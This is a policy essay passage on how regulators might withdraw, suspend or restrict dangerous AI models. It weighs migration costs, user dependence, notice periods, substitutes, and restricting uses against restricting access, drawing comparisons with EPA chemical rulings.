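In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

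The chairs' estimate is not neutral, because they want to discourage companies from adopting these models, but it is plausible for large organisations. Besides deleting the model file, which takes seconds, a company has to find every product that depends on it, choose a replacement, repeat any fine-tuning and test the results. If a company has built 40 tools on one model and a single team needs two weeks to move and test each, the work would take 80 weeks, or about a year and a half. Some tools might also contain the model without the company's knowledge because a supplier put it there.

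The recommendation resembles the EPA's treatment of chlorine plants. A ban on new purchases imposes little burden and prevents the problem from growing, while existing users can have more time to switch.

### The cost to people who depend on the model

Withdrawal can also harm the users of a hosted model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were emotionally attached to it. OpenAI could easily restore the model because it had removed it for commercial reasons. A regulator that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would face similar complaints but couldn't resolve them by restoring the model.

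Businesses need notice as well. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That may be enough for a simple chatbot, but a hospital that has to validate a new system before using it with patients could need much longer. An emergency suspension would come without warning, so firms in critical services would need to have tested a fallback in advance.

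Users may also replace a withdrawn product with something more dangerous. The court in the first asbestos case wanted the EPA to consider the dangers of substitutes, and DuPont's replacement for PFOA shows why. If a regulator withdrew a hosted model with good safeguards, some customers would turn to an open-weight model with none. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol after the WordPress discovery would also have taken it away from Calif, which used it shortly afterwards to find the first PHP flaw and help get it fixed.

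These drawbacks affect how a regulator should remove a very dangerous model, but they do not justify leaving it on the market. The regulator could bar new customers immediately, let hospitals and other critical users continue under close supervision, and give everyone else a deadline to stop. This is easier with a hosted model than it was with asbestos, because the provider knows who its customers are and can apply a different rule to each.

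### Restricting a use or removing the model

These costs are a strong reason to restrict only a general-purpose model's dangerous uses, since it may have millions of harmless users and a handful of dangerous ones. A narrow restriction is also easier to defend in court. The methylene chloride ruling required the EPA to justify its restrictions use by use, and the Commission would have to show that withdrawing a model was proportionate.

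A chemical's uses are easier to separate than an AI model's. An inspector can see whether a factory is making batteries or household spray, but the same request for a model to find errors in code could come from the code's owner or from a thief. Kues found the WordPress flaw by adapting instructions that OpenAI had written for a mathematics problem. A rule against "offensive hacking" would depend on the provider's ability to tell what each customer intended.

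Both positions are right about some dangers. A restriction on use works best when the output itself is recognisable, as with sexualised images of real people. A filter can check each image before the user sees it, usually without information about why the user asked for it.

When a model's output looks the same whether the user is well-meaning or malicious, the provider can restrict who uses the model instead of what they use it for. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by offering it only to vetted partners. This keeps the model available to many defenders, but it excludes independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Somebody could also still steal the model's parameters or misuse an approved account.

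Complete withdrawal makes sense if neither approach can keep the risk acceptable. A regulator could order a short suspension of a hosted model while it checked whether either approach would work, since the provider can restore the service as quickly as it stopped it. With an open-weight model, the regulator would have to decide before release.
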